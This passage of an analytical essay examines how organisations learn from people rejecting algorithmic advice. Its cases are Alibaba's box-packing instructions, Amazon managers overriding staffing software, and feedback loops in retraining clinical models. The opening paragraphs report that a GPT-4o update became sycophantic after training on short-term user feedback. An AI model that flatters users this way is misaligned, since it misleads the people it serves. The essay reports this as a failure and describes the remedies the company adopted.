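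OpenAI also overruled experts when it released the update. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. Many approving users had outweighed a few experts whose objection was vague but correct, much as 49 habitual acceptances outweighed one specialist in the earlier example.

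In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. It later committed to testing for sycophancy before a release, and to blocking a release because of experts' reservations even when user tests look good.

### Instructions that anticipate the packer

A company can also learn from rejections without training a model to please people. In warehouses run by the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which box to use for an order and how to pack it. It is designed to leave little empty space, and a tight fit can make an order hard to pack. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2022) that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box.

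Sun and colleagues identify two reasons why workers deviate from an algorithm's instructions. Sometimes a worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution, which they call an information deviation. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or doesn't want to carry out the instructions exactly. For example, they might not be able to fit everything into a tightly packed box.

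Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when a worker would probably switch to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. For two weeks in 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages the model flagged, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) puts the potential saving for Alibaba at more than $2.6 million a year.

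Alibaba assigned orders at random and measured packing time, so the experiment shows that the new instructions made packing faster. Fewer switches alone would show only that workers agreed with the instructions more often, which an algorithm could achieve by always prescribing the largest box.

It's less clear how much cardboard they used. Under the old algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for 70.5% of the packages the model singled out. If the new algorithm prescribed a larger box for all of these, it would have wasted material on many that fit well enough in the smaller one. Whether that's worthwhile depends on the cost of boxes and workers' time.

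The experiment seems to contradict Singh and colleagues' warning about suppression bias, since the algorithm stopped giving instructions that workers found hard to follow. But a slightly larger box does the same job, and training hundreds of people to pack more tightly might cost more than it saves. In the clinical example, referral isn't a good substitute for a drug that keeps people out of hospital, and Clinician B could learn to prescribe it. So a developer who knows that users reject an instruction because it's hard to follow still needs to know what would happen if an easier one replaced it.

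### Managers who override staffing software

Amazon has considered the opposite approach, restricting rejections. Its warehouse software recommends how many people to assign to each area and when to move them. In July 2026, El HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'* relayed a Business Insider report, based on internal documents and messages, that managers kept overriding these recommendations and that one manager asked the engineers to switch the system off immediately.

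Managers complained that the software moved people away after a brief dip in packages, even though the work could return within minutes. It also ignored differences in what workers could do. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, strong worker was much better at chasing packages than a small 67-year-old colleague. These objections rest on information that the managers had and the software lacked. Other objections had less to do with the quality of the advice. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, internal documents acknowledged that some warehouses overstaffed areas and hid hours by editing time records.

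According to one Amazon document, the company couldn't properly measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers followed it. Another document listed enforcement as the goal for 2026. An Amazon spokesperson disputed the report's main premise, saying the company was testing the software at a small number of US sites, managers still made the final decisions, and the report relied partly on an early planning document.

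The argument about measurement has some merit. If a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody sees what following it would have led to, which is the selective labels problem again. But Amazon could solve this without enforcing every recommendation. It could enforce a random sample, compare the results with similar shifts where managers were free to override, and continue to learn from the managers' objections. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did something similar in a retail field experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries, which blocked some of the price changes staff had proposed. The experiment blocked only changes that an algorithm expected to do relatively badly, so it doesn't show whether the more promising ones should go ahead.

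Amazon has tried restricting overrides before. BloombergQuint reported that in the spring of 2019, executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, an earlier staffing program, and mostly not to intervene. A former manager recalled that the idea was to let the program fail so that its developers could learn from it. At first, the software overreacted to modest changes, which resembles the complaint seven years later about brief dips. A warehouse can usually recover from a badly staffed shift, but a hospital couldn't test a doctor's objection this way because patients could be harmed.

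### Retraining on decisions that the model influenced

Cursor deliberately trains on users' reactions to its current model, because its method scores the model's own actions by how users respond. A hospital that retrains a model on doctors' decisions instead treats each decision as the right answer, even though the old model helped produce it.

We can follow the effect over several rounds with the quantities from the earlier calculations. Suppose that every decision is yes or no, and that each new model exactly reproduces the decisions in its training data. If the old model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the final decision is wrong when the expert accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one:

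$$e_{\text{new}} = e(1-s) + (1-e)f$$

The table applies this to two of the experts introduced earlier.

| Expert | Errors at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful ($s = 0.6$, $f = 0.1$) | 30% | 19% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Careful ($s = 0.6$, $f = 0.1$) | 10% | 13% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Accepts almost everything ($s = 0.1$, $f = 0.02$) | 30% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 16.7% |
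| Accepts almost everything ($s = 0.1$, $f = 0.02$) | 10% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 16.7% |

The long-run error rate is $f/(s+f)$, whatever the model's initial error rate. It depends only on the likelihood ratio of a rejection. With a ratio of 6, the model ends up wrong on one decision in seven. The careful expert quickly improves a poor model but makes a good one worse, because most of the good model's recommendations that she rejects are right. The expert who accepts almost everything changes either model slowly.

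When the error rate of the last model in the table rises from 10% to 13.1%, the share of its recommendations that the expert accepts falls only from 97.2% to 96.9%. A hospital that tracked only the acceptance rate would conclude that nothing had changed, even though errors had risen by nearly a third.

Training doesn't copy every label, so a model trained on enough similar cases can average out experts' random mistakes and do better than the table suggests. It can't average out mistakes that experts consistently make on the same kind of patient. It also can't average out the earlier model's mistakes if experts usually accept them, and it then learns those mistakes as if they were the experts' opinion.

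Training on patient outcomes avoids copying doctors' decisions, but the model can influence outcomes too. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that a successful tool changes treatment, and therefore the data, so an update can remove a useful signal. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of a crisis, and treatment would lower the risk to 10%. The model flags all of them. Doctors treat 800 and reject the warning for the other 200. In each group, 80 patients have a crisis, or 16% overall. A new model trained on these outcomes estimates a risk of 16%. If it flags patients only above 20%, it stops flagging such patients. If doctors then stop treating them, 400 in every 1,000 will have a crisis.

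In this example, a developer could avoid the mistake by recording whether doctors accepted or rejected each warning. The developer could then see a risk of 40% among the 200 untreated patients and 10% among the treated ones. But doctors don't choose at random whom to leave untreated. If they reject the warning mostly for patients who look well, the untreated group might have a risk of only 15%, and the developer would still underestimate the risk the treated patients would have faced without treatment.

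A prediction can also make itself come true. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a system whose prognosis influences treatment in a way that reinforces the prognosis. For example, a model might give a patient little chance of survival, and the doctors might then stop intensive treatment. The patient dies, and the prediction counts as correct in the next round of training. The data will contain evidence against the prognosis only if a doctor rejects it and continues treatment, and the patient lives.

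Some outcomes also depend on the opinion of whoever records them. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. Staff judge whether a patient is delirious, and a high predicted risk could affect that judgement, so the researchers hid the predictions from the assessors.

A hospital could do something similar with treatment decisions by recording the doctor's choice, in a random sample of cases, before showing her the recommendation. The model wouldn't have influenced those choices, but the hospital still wouldn't learn the outcomes of untreated patients, because the doctor might change her mind after seeing the advice. To observe those outcomes, the hospital would have to withhold the recommendation entirely for some patients. That's easier to justify for a new model of uncertain value than for one that already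 seems to prevent harm.
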